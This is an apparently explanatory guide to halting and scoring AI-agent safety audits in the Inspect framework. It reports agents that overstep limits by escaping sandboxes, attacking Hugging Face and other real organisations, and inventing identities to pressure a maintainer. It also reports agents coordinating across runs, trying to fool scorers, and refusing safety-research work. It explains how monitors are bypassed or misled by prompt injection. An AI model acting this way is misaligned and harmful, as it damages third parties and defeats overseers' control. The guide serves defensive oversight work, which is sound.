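The UK AI Security Institute warns of this problem, which it calls *distribution shift*. In its example, only certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, so runs with those inputs get more attempts and therefore more chances to succeed. It advises auditors who allow reruns to check afterwards that the results of retried runs don't differ significantly from those of other runs.

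This advice works if some scenarios both crash more and have a different harm rate. But it would miss the bias in the 10% example, where the retried runs and the others both end up 5.5% harmful. Comparing either group with the crashed attempts reveals the bias, because 50 of those 95 attempts (53%) were harmful.

Auditors therefore need to score crashed attempts. Inspect has an option to score a run from whatever it had done before the error, but if reruns are on, it scores only the last attempt. A safer method is to turn reruns off, score the errors, let the batch continue past them, and repeat the failed runs later as a batch rerun. Each attempt then has its own log and score. This needs some care:

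- The scorer has to work with an incomplete transcript, and it may not be able to examine a crashed sandbox.
- With these settings, Inspect marks the log as a success however many runs crashed, so the auditor has to count the errors.
- Inspect's automatic clean-up can delete interrupted logs that earlier attempts left behind.

Even after scoring every attempt, the auditor has to decide which ones count. Keeping the harmful crashes and rerunning only the 45 harmless ones gives those runs a second chance to be harmful, which raises the measured harm rate to about 10.5%. Counting only first attempts avoids this but leaves the 45 harmless crashes censored.

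### Refusals

A refusal isn't a technical failure, but it does leave the auditor without the behaviour the scenario was meant to test. There are four ways to treat it:

| Treatment | Setting in Inspect | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as an outcome | The default | The model together with its filter |
| Count it as an error | `fail_on_refusal` | Only the runs without a filter refusal |
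| Ask again | `retry_refusals` | A user who asks several times |
| Pass it to another model | `fallback_models` | A mixture of models |

**Scoring a refusal as an outcome** makes sense if the deployed agent will have the same filter, but it can make the agent look safer than it is. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes the equivalent problem in ability tests, where a refusal typically scores zero and looks like a real failure.

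**Counting a refusal as an error** makes it visible, but under Inspect's default settings the first refusal would then stop the whole evaluation, so the auditor also has to allow errors. Inspect's option for rerunning errors would also rerun these refusals, even if the auditor turned it on only to deal with crashed sandboxes. Unless the auditor excludes them, the setting that counts refusals as errors also covers the models that grade the runs, which may refuse to read a harmful transcript.

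Retrying refused requests makes a model look more willing than it is. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and its replies are independent, an audit that allows three retries will record a refusal only about 13% of the time, because the model has to refuse four times in a row. That rate is right for a user who keeps trying but too low for one who asks once. Among Inspect's built-in agents, `react` defaults to no retries after a refusal and `deepagent` defaults to three.

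**Passing the request to a fallback model** keeps the run going but changes which model is being audited. Inspect supports this only for recent Claude models through Anthropic's own service. For example, if Claude Fable 5's safety classifier declines a request, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it. Later steps may go straight to the fallback model, so Opus 4.8 could produce most of a long run that is labelled as Fable 5. Inspect records which model answered each call and how many calls in each run went to a fallback. It can't record why the first model declined, because Anthropic doesn't report the reason when another model takes over.

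As with an agent's own cost controls, the fallback should stay on if the auditor is testing a product that includes it, and off if the audit is about a single model.

None of these settings catches a model that refuses in ordinary text. UK AISI's 2025 case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covers all 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each tried 71 security puzzles ten times. One model did not engage with the task at all in about 30% of its attempts. It mostly used the tool for submitting answers to apologise and decline, while the harness kept prompting it to continue, so these transcripts ran to about 800 messages each. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

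Refusals can also be a finding. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to work on safety research. An audit that reran refusals until the model agreed would have hidden this. The refusals also weaken the main result a little, since a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it.

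It is usually best to give refusals their own category and report two harm rates. If the agent refuses 200 of 1,000 runs and does harm in 20, the harm rate is 2% of all runs and 2.5% of the 800 runs it did not refuse. The first rate suits a deployment with the same filter. The second is closer to what might happen without the filter, but it could still be too low, because the refused scenarios may be the most dangerous ones.

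### Planned repeats are not retries

The four attempts at each scenario in the worked example are planned repeats, meaning the auditor fixes their number in advance and counts every result. A retry happens because of how an earlier attempt ended, and its result usually replaces the earlier one. Replacing results on this basis causes the bias, which would be much worse if the supervisor retried runs because a check had flagged them.

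Repeats matter because rare harm is more likely to occur at least once over many attempts. If each run has a 2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance that all ten are harmful is practically zero.

"At least one of *k*" measures whether the agent can do something at all, which matters if one harmful action is enough to cause serious damage. Safe behaviour usually needs to be reliable, which is what "all of *k*" measures. A user who relies on an agent to ask permission before deleting files needs it to ask every time. An agent that is safe in 98% of runs has only an 82% chance of being safe in all of ten runs.

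The two measures can also separate audits that have the same average, such as the two possible spreads of the worked example's 20 harmful runs:

| | 20 scenarios, one harmful attempt each | 5 scenarios, four harmful attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 2% | 2% |
| Scenarios with at least one harmful attempt | 8% | 2% |
| Scenarios with four harmful attempts | 0% | 2% |

Inspect can calculate both measures with its `at_least_{n}` setting, using n = 1 for "at least one" and n = 4 for "all".

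UK AISI's study of security puzzles counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. By this measure, the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks. This is a sensible measure of ability, since one success shows that the model can solve the task. But it is a poor measure of reliability, because a task solved once in ten attempts counts the same as one solved every time.

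The chance that at least one of *k* attempts produces a harmful run rises with *k*, so auditors can only compare results that use the same number of attempts. Retries can increase that number without anyone noticing. If the supervisor reruns each refusal up to three times, a scenario with four planned attempts can get up to 16 chances to produce a harmful run.

### Runs with effects outside the sandbox

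A rerun resets the sandbox but doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. Suppose an agent creates an account on an outside service at step 12 and the sandbox crashes at step 15. On the second attempt, the service replies that the account already exists, so the agent faces a different scenario. If the agent had sent emails or placed orders before the crash, the rerun could repeat them.

Engineers face the same problem with ordinary software. Amazon warns that a timeout doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the service may have carried out the request before the connection failed. It considers calls with side effects unsafe to retry unless they are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. Some services achieve this by using a unique token for each request to recognise and ignore repeats.

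Tokens work when a program resends exactly the same request. They don't help much with a rerun, because the agent may word its email differently or write to someone else, and the service can't detect that this is a second attempt at the same scenario.

Resuming from a checkpoint can be worse. If the last checkpoint was at step 10 and the agent sent an email at step 12, the restored conversation doesn't include the email, so the agent may well send another. Inspect's usage counts also return to their checkpoint values, so the run's cap no longer covers what the agent used between the checkpoint and the crash.

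Auditors can avoid most of this by putting a simulated copy of the service inside the sandbox, where it resets with everything else. If the agent has to use a real service, the supervisor should not retry automatically once the agent has changed anything outside the sandbox. It should record the error and let a person decide whether to retry, since they can first find out what happened and undo it.

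### Ending runs that hang

A run that hangs doesn't trigger a retry because it hasn't failed. When someone eventually kills the harness and reruns the batch, the same run starts and hangs again. The UK AI Security Institute warns that for agents this can repeat indefinitely, since Inspect by default treats every run in progress during a crash as unfinished.

A clock-time cap prevents most of these cases. For the rest, Inspect shows how long each run has been idle and what it is waiting for, so an operator can step in before killing anything. If one command is stuck, the operator can cancel only that command, and the agent receives an ordinary timeout message and carries on. Some commands ignore the cancellation, and then the operator has to cancel the run.

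After a crash, the auditor can tell Inspect to record the unfinished runs as stopped by an operator, so that they don't start again. Inspect can then mark the batch as complete if every planned run had at least started. This could hide a larger problem, such as a provider outage that froze half the batch, so the auditor can set Inspect to leave all the unfinished runs open if they exceed a given share of the batch, such as 10%. Closing the batch also makes earlier errors final, unless the auditor explicitly retries them.

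The hung runs are still censored, even though the log now shows success, and they may not be a random sample. An agent can hang because of its own choices, for example by starting a program and waiting for it forever, so the auditor should read the transcript before blaming the infrastructure.

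## Halting a run when a check flags harm

A *halt* ends a run, or a whole batch, because a check has flagged harm. It is complete only when the supervisor has stopped making model calls for the run, stopped carrying out the agent's actions, and ended everything the agent started. Several milder controls can look like a halt to an operator but leave the agent, or something it started, running.

### How a halt differs from blocking, pausing, draining and cancelling

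A check in Inspect can halt a run by returning the decision "terminate". A person halts runs with control commands, in which a `sample` is one run and a `task` is normally the whole batch.

| Control | In Inspect | The flagged run | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | `reject` | Continues without that action | Continue |
| Ask a person | Human approver | Waits at the proposed action | Continue |
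| Halt one run | `terminate` | Ends | Continue |
| Cancel one run | `sample cancel` | Ends | Continue |
| Pause the batch | `task pause` | Continues | Running ones continue, the rest wait |
| Pause it hard | `task pause --now` | Stops at its next model call | Running ones stop the same way, the rest wait |
| Drain the batch | `task drain` | Continues to its normal end | Running ones finish, the rest never start |
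| Cancel the batch | `task cancel` | Ends | All end |

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 runs in the worked example have finished, 350 are waiting and 50 are in progress when a check flags one of the 50. Draining drops the 350 waiting runs but lets all 50 continue, including the flagged one. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an hour-long run will still take an hour. Cancelling the batch interrupts all 50 and keeps their transcripts, but doesn't score them unless the operator uses `--action score`, which scores each run on what it had done so far. An operator can undo a pause, but not a drain or a cancellation.

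The institute suggests pausing a batch while someone investigates a suspicious transcript, but an ordinary pause lets the suspicious run continue. A hard pause stops the run at the next model call, so a command the agent has already proposed still executes. Paused time also counts toward the run's clock-time cap, so a run held overnight may end because it reached the cap.

An operator can also interrupt an agent and send it a new instruction, such as to leave a file alone. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, Inspect logs both the interruption and the message. The rest of the run shows how the agent behaves after the correction. Some custom agents can't be interrupted this way, so an operator can only watch them, cancel a command or cancel the run.

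A cancellation counts as a halt only if it was made because a check flagged harm. Operators use the same command to cancel stalled runs, so they should record why they cancelled each run.

### Where the check sits

A check can examine the action an agent proposes, the result of that action, the whole record of the run so far, or effects outside the agent, such as network traffic.

| Position | What it can catch | Harm possible before the halt |
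|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Commands that are harmful on their face | Earlier actions that looked harmless |
| Result | Harm that shows only in the output | The action itself |
| Whole record | Harmless-looking steps that add up to harm | Most or all of the sequence |
| Outside the agent | Effects missing from the transcript | Anything that has already left the sandbox |

**Checks on the proposed action** are the only ones in this list that can prevent the action they flag. In Inspect, an approval policy assigns tools to approvers. An auditor could allow a short list of shell commands and send all others to a person. In a similar example in Microsoft's *Approval workflows*, the agent may always search documents, may never delete a database, and needs a person's approval to transfer money or send email. That example allows any tool that no rule mentions, whereas Inspect rejects such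 tools once a policy is active.

The check can be very simple. In an example Meridian Labs gives for its auditing tool Petri, a rule rejects messages containing words such as "password". The rule takes almost no time to run, but it would also block a harmless message about resetting a password.

A model can judge context better. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can send requests to act beyond its sandbox to a second agent, which returns a decision and a reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer gets a shortened transcript and the exact action proposed, and that after a denial the main agent is told to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. This blocks an action without halting the run. Some agent toolkits call a check that ends the whole run a *tripwire*.

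If an approver rejects a call from an off-the-shelf agent, Inspect discards every call in the same reply and prompts the model to try again. After three rejected replies in a row, it ends the run. Such a run can have a flag on record even though no harmful action took place, so the auditor should count it separately from runs in which the agent did harm.

A check on proposed actions misses any action that bypasses it. In one mode of Codex's command-line version, the model proposes a single script that can call several tools. The UK AI Security Institute warns that Inspect's approval policies cover the launch of the script but not its calls to tools on the host machine. Inspect also can't intercept tools that run on the model provider's side. Since 6 October 2026, it has blocked remote tool servers of this kind while an approval policy is active.

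**Checks on the result** became part of Inspect on 16 September 2026, according to UK AISI. A reviewer runs after the tool finishes but before the model receives the output, and it can continue, terminate or escalate. In the disk-space scenario, halting here would keep the passwords in the folder listing from reaching the model.

**Checks on the whole record** are meant to detect harm that no single step reveals. For example, an agent might delete a log file at step 6 and its only backup at step 19. Either deletion could be a reasonable way to free up space, but together they erase the log. If the check runs on proposed actions, it can flag the second deletion before it happens, though it can't restore the first file.

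OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes this as checking whether a sequence of actions is heading towards an unauthorised outcome and alerting the people overseeing the session. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. A replay shows whether a monitor catches known failures, but not whether it catches new ones.

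**Checks outside the agent** don't rely on a complete transcript. Transcripts can have gaps. On 28 October 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault that had let agent commands bypass transcript recording and output checks. A network monitor could still have detected traffic from those commands, but unless a monitor also blocks traffic, it reports data that has already left. A check for new accounts on an outside service might not find one until hours after the run has ended. It can also be hard to tell which run to halt if 50 share one network address, so each run should have its own address and credentials.

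Inspect's Sentinel monitors can examine a call when the model proposes it, just before the tool runs, or after the result comes back. According to the UK AI Security Institute, an auditor must combine monitors with at least one *protocol* or mark them as observers. Since 15 October 2026, a monitor can also call the run's scorer. Sentinels need a separate package and their interface may change without notice, so an auditor should record the versions of both packages.

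### Monitors that read the agent's text

A monitor can work from metadata alone, such as which tools the agent calls, how long the calls take and how many tokens the model uses. Or it can read what the agent writes and what its tools return. Reading the text reveals far more, but it also gives the agent a way to influence the monitor.

The risk is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in text it is supposed to read as data. The instructions can come from the agent or from material it reads. For example, a web page the agent opened could contain an instruction to report everything as safe, and the monitor would read it along with the rest of the transcript.

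Inspect's control commands leave out agent text unless the operator asks for it. They also withhold error messages, because an error can repeat the agent's output. The UK AI Security Institute reasons that a monitor that never sees this text can't be misled by instructions in it. It advises treating any monitor that does read the text as exposed to prompt injection, and limiting what that monitor can do.

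A check that uses only metadata can detect that a run has stalled, that an agent has suddenly made 200 calls, or that it has used a tool the scenario doesn't need. It misses most of the harm in the worked example, because opening the other team's password file and listing an ordinary folder both appear in the metadata as a shell command that took half a second.

Most audits will therefore need a monitor that reads text. To limit the damage from injection, the auditor can give the monitor no tools, accept only "flag" or "no flag" as its answer, and never let "no flag" grant the agent extra permissions. Injected text could still suppress a flag or cause a false one, but a second check that doesn't read the text, such as a firewall or a limit on the number of outside messages, would remain in force.

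### A timeline with parallel agents and a slow check

A check's position in the run determines how early it can flag harm. The actual delay also depends on how long the check takes and what the agents do in the meantime.

Suppose a run has four sub-agents working in one sandbox, and each starts a new action every 10 seconds. Checking the result of each action takes 25 seconds, and the agents don't wait for the check to finish.

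| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sub-agent A does something harmful, and the check starts reading the result |
| 2 to 24 | The four sub-agents start 10 more actions |
| 25 | The check reports a flag, and the supervisor starts cancelling the run |
| 26 | Sub-agent D starts another action |
| 28 | The supervisor has stopped all four sub-agents |

The sub-agents start 11 actions after the harmful one. In general, if *n* agents each start an action every *s* seconds, the check takes *c* seconds and cancelling takes *d* seconds, the number of further actions is about:

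n(c + d) / s

In the example, this gives 4 × 28 / 10, or about 11 actions. Halving the time the check takes would save about five of them, and halving the number of agents would save slightly more.

The supervisor could instead make each sub-agent wait for the check on its own last action. Sub-agent A would then do nothing more, and the other three would start at most one action each, because each step would take 35 seconds. But a 40-step run would take 1,000 seconds longer, or about 17 minutes.

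A compromise is to wait only before actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting files or contacting another machine, and to check the others while the agent continues. If 2 of the 40 steps are hard to undo, the run waits an extra 50 seconds. This works only if the supervisor can recognise such actions quickly, and the password listing shows that a command that looks harmless may not be harmless.

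### Ending everything the run has started

The supervisor has to enforce a halt from outside the agent's process, because the model may ignore an instruction to stop. A program that halts the run from inside the sandbox is little more reliable, since an agent that can run shell commands might kill or change it, even by accident while cleaning up processes.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that operate networks and cloud services. They propose that each level of authority should have its own permitted tools, budgets, ways to reverse changes, and checks that the agent can't bypass. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that make changes, which most need a reliable halt.

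Agents also must not be able to reach the connection that operators use to control them. Inspect's control commands work only for the same user on the same machine. Its separate server for live intervention has no built-in login, and UK AISI warns that anyone who can reach its port can direct the agent. The sandbox should therefore have no network route to that port.

Even from outside, ending the model calls isn't enough. A halt also has to deal with the following:

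- **Background jobs.** An agent can start a program that keeps running after the command returns. To end it reliably, the supervisor has to stop the whole sandbox. If a command ignores its cancellation and cancelling the run fails too, the UK AI Security Institute's last resort is to kill the harness, which also interrupts every other run it is handling.
- **Sub-agents.** If the supervisor ends only the main agent, its sub-agents may continue. Checks also need to cover the moment when one agent hands control to another, which Inspect's review stage has done since 9 October 2026.
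- **Credentials.** A password or access key works from anywhere until someone revokes it. If all 50 parallel runs share one key, revoking it stops 49 innocent runs too. A separate key for each run that expires after an hour avoids this. The supervisor can't revoke a credential it doesn't know about, such as the password to an account that the agent created for itself.

A halted run can leave its sandbox running if the clean-up fails. Until a fix on 22 September 2026, cancelling a run in Inspect during sandbox setup could skip the clean-up, and with some providers the sandbox kept running. Auditors should therefore compare the list of live sandboxes with the list of live runs after a halt.

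Deleting a sandbox also deletes the evidence of what happened in it. To preserve that evidence, a supervisor can first refuse new actions, cut off the network and revoke the run's credentials, then copy the files and logs before deleting the sandbox. Unless the sandbox system can freeze background jobs, they may keep changing files inside the sandbox during the copying, but they can no longer reach anything outside it.

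### A supervisor that counts instead of judging

A check on whether an action looks harmful can be wrong. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a supervisor that instead tracks what has happened so far and blocks any action whose preconditions aren't met.

They use a *Petri net*, a mathematical model that has no connection with the Petri auditing tool. It consists of *places*, which hold *marks*, and *transitions*, which use up marks and create new ones. Here a transition is an action or event, and a mark can stand for an approval or a unit of budget. If M(p) is the number of marks in place p, an action t can happen only if every place holds enough marks:

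M(p) ≥ Pre(p, t)

Pre(p, t) is the number of marks that the action takes from p. If the action happens and adds Post(p, t) marks, the new number is:

M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t)

One example is the rule that an agent may not release software more times than a person has approved a release. The net has a place for unused approvals, which starts empty. Each approval adds one mark and each release removes one. After one approval and one release the place is empty again, so the supervisor blocks a second release, no matter how persuasive the agent's request is or whether a hidden instruction led to it.

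The supervisor cannot control some events, such as the result of a command or a person's decision. It must therefore refuse any action after which such events alone could lead to a forbidden state, as well as actions that are themselves forbidden. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent starts rolling out a release, and an incident then freezes all releases. If the rollout completes by itself, the release could go live during the freeze. They found that safe deployment needs a later step that the supervisor can still refuse, which a two-stage rollout provides.

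If an agent's email goes out as soon as the agent calls the tool, halting the run a second later won't stop it. If the tool instead puts the email in a queue for a separate step to send, the supervisor can halt the run before the email goes out. An auditor can make many actions stoppable this way by changing the tools instead of improving the check.

Gu and Zhu also consider how much a supervisor interferes with the agent. An agent that receives a refusal can propose something else, and each new proposal requires a model call. Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor designed to refuse as little as possible at each moment can cause arbitrarily more of these calls than a stricter one that is also safe. For instance, it may be worth requiring the security scan first, so that the agent doesn't reach a point where it keeps asking to release too early. In one illustrative case, this is worthwhile if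 the chance of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%. A wrong estimate of that chance wastes calls but doesn't make the supervisor unsafe.

The safety proof holds for every sequence of proposals, which testing a classifier can't establish. But the proof applies to a real system only under four assumptions, which require that the net match what is happening and that nothing bypass the harness. The net can also grow exponentially as the auditor tracks more detail. It doesn't judge content, so it would let through a permitted message that contained a secret. The net therefore suits rules about order and number, such as "at most one outside message per run", and an audit would still need other checks for most kinds of harm.

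Inspect applies a small version of this idea when an off-the-shelf agent uses tools on the host machine. By default, a tool runs only if the model proposed the call, only once per proposal, and only with the approved arguments.

### When one flag should stop more than one run

A flag normally concerns one run, but its cause may affect other runs. The supervisor therefore needs rules for extending a halt from one run to all attempts at the same scenario, or to the whole batch.

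The case for stopping only the flagged run, rather than the whole batch, is that the purpose of the audit is to find harmful runs. Suppose 2% of runs are harmful and the check flags all of them, plus another 1% of runs by mistake. If any flag ended the batch, the batch would end after about 33 runs on average, and the auditor would learn little about the remaining scenarios.

Stopping the scenario makes sense if the fault lies in its environment. For example, an auditor might have copied a password from a real server into the scenario, believing it was invented. All four attempts would contain the password, so one flag that reveals the mistake is reason enough to stop them all. A flag for misbehaviour by the agent is not enough reason to stop them all, because the other attempts show whether the agent misbehaves once or every time.

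One confirmed case of a flaw that every run shares is enough to justify stopping the batch. If one container contacts a real outside machine because its network settings are wrong, the other 999 runs probably have the same settings. The agents in those runs may not have done anything wrong yet, but nothing would contain them if they did.

A less certain sign is an unusual number of flags. The supervisor could pause the batch if it sees six or more flags in any block of 50 runs. With the 3% flag rate above, this would happen by chance in about 0.4% of blocks, or in about 7% of batches with 20 blocks. If a shared fault raised the flag rate to 20%, a block would trigger the pause about 95% of the time. These figures assume that flags in different runs are independent. If the four attempts at a scenario run together and tend to go wrong together, the supervisor should count flagged scenarios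 instead of flagged runs.

These rules lead to different commands:

| Evidence | What to stop | In Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on the agent's behaviour in a sound sandbox | The run | `terminate` |
| Something real in one scenario's environment | All attempts at the scenario | `sample cancel` for each |
| Unusually many flags | The batch, until a person has looked | `task pause --now` |
| Confirmed contact with an outside system | The batch | `task cancel` |

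If an operator cancels an attempt before it starts, a later retry of the batch will run it. An auditor who stops a scenario because its environment is unsafe should therefore also remove or repair the scenario.

Widening the halt also has to be fast. If 50 agents each start an action every 10 seconds and a person takes two minutes to respond, the agents start 600 more actions in that time. The supervisor should pause the batch before it requests a person's decision. It can alert people through a messaging service, as Inspect does when an approval is waiting. AWS recommends a time limit on such requests, after which the system sends the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. For a batch paused because of possible harm, the safe default is to stay paused.

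The widest halt stops all use of a model. OpenAI did this internally when it paused access to its long-running model. According to IT Brief UK, the failures emerged while the rollout was still limited and monitored. OpenAI presumably went that far because its existing tests had missed the failures, so it couldn't tell which other uses were safe.

### Stopping at once or letting a contained run finish

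A sealed sandbox reduces the need to halt, as the disk-space example showed, but an auditor may be wrong about the seal. Until 14 October 2026, for example, Inspect's Docker sandboxes did not by default block configurations that let the agent write to folders on the host machine. An auditor could have overlooked such a folder and concluded that a flagged run could do no damage. Longer runs also give the agent more chances to find a gap. OpenAI similarly says that its own model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

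Letting a run finish shows what the agent does next, and it also keeps a false flag from harming the audit. For example, a check might flag the agent for opening a file called "passwords" that turns out to contain test data. If the run continues, the rest of the transcript may make this clear, and the result still covers the whole run.

The other reason is that complete runs let the auditor compare checks. Since 28 October 2026, Inspect has been able to rebuild from a run's log the steps that a sentinel would have seen. An auditor could run all 1,000 attempts once, try several monitors on the logs, and count which runs each would have stopped and how early. This isn't possible with runs that a check has halted, because a slower or more lenient check might have let them go further. However, replays can't show how the agent would have reacted to a blocked action.

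Whether to halt at a flag can depend on the scenario. If a scenario uses only invented data and has no network, the checks on the agent can record flags without acting, while a monitor outside the sandbox halts the run if anything gets out. If a scenario needs a real service, the supervisor should check each action before it happens and halt at the first flag. The auditor should choose the rule for each scenario before the batch starts and apply it to every attempt, so that the scenario's harm rate doesn't mix complete and shortened runs.

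## What stopped the evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity evaluations attacked the computers of real organisations. Although these evaluations measured models' ability to break into systems rather than their tendency to misbehave, they ran much like a batch safety audit, and someone eventually had to halt them. The evaluators' own reports describe how long it took anyone to notice the attacks and what the evaluators then stopped.

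### AISI: 122 runs with open internet access

In an evaluation that began on 25 July, AISI tested seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for an agent to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's own systems. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block help with hacking. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and put some systems off limits. But as OpenAI (2026) notes, they didn't specify how the agents could use the internet.

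In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Most of these were part of one attempt by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. Detection might have taken longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

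The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages that invited other agents on the same challenge to cooperate and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Halting the first run would not have prevented this unless someone had also revoked the token.

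GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43, or 21%. But a run that can reach an earlier run's accounts from the start isn't a fresh attempt, so the rate for Mythos 5 may be different when runs are properly separated.

### OpenAI: the attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. The sandboxes were supposed to have no open route to the internet, but agents could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI (2026) reports that agents used flaws in this service to reach the internet from 8 July, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and ran code on 41 of its production servers.

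OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

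OpenAI had several warnings before the alert that finally ended the runs:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts didn't learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
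| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the right evaluation, but they let it continue. On 5 July OpenAI interrupted the evaluations, then restarted them after closing the flaw it had found. Agents soon found another flaw and rebuilt the message board within about a day of the restart. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

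Credentials again remained available after the runs that found them had ended. One agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed, then posted them for the other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate run on 19 July in which another model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

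Most of the activity had already stopped by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down, but they don't know why. A time limit on each run is an unlikely cause, because two batches that had started at different times stopped together.

### Irregular: a sandbox with an unnoticed connection

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, across three incidents, the model had broken into real organisations' systems.

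All six took place in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. The instructions told the model that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but carried on.
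- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The public registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour.
- In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion itself.

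Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same kind of mistake had affected OpenAI's models, one of which had exploited a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. Irregular paused the evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were or what first revealed the problem. Meta disclosed a similar break-in the following week. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) attributes that break-in to a testing company's misconfiguration too.

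### Where the alarms came from

| Case | Scale | Alarm that led to the halt | Position | Harm to alarm | Alarm to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 runs | Unusual data transfers | Outside the harness | Up to 3 days | About an hour |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents | Unusual use of credentials | Outside the harness | 8 days | Stopping began the same day |
| Anthropic, Irregular | 141,006 runs reviewed | Transcripts of past runs | Later review | Up to about 3 months | Same day |
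| OpenAI, Irregular | Not given | Notice from Irregular | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Three cases had a known alarm, and none of those alarms came from a check inside the harness. AISI says it had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

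Nearly all of the delay came before the alarm, so cancelling the runs faster would have made little difference without also detecting the problem sooner. If AISI had ended its runs in one minute instead of an hour, the agents would have run for about an hour less, out of as many as three days.

### What would have ended the incidents sooner

The reports don't test most of the controls that might have helped. The answers below are inferences from the published accounts, not findings.

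| Case | A cap on each run | A check on each action | A network rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Perhaps, in the longest runs | Probably | Very probably |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Perhaps | Probably, if it had halted runs by itself | Only a stricter one than OpenAI had |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, Irregular | Unlikely where the attack was simple | Probably, if it knew which targets were in scope | Yes, if someone had tested it |

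**Caps** look most useful in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning drove most of the activity. A lower cap on the unsolved tasks would have ended many of the runs involved, but it could also have hidden a model's first success at one of those tasks. Because the agents shared their discoveries, a new run could also continue where a capped one had stopped.

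OpenAI offers some evidence for a **check on each action**, estimating that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they didn't do on 27 June. A check that halts the run automatically doesn't need staff to act.

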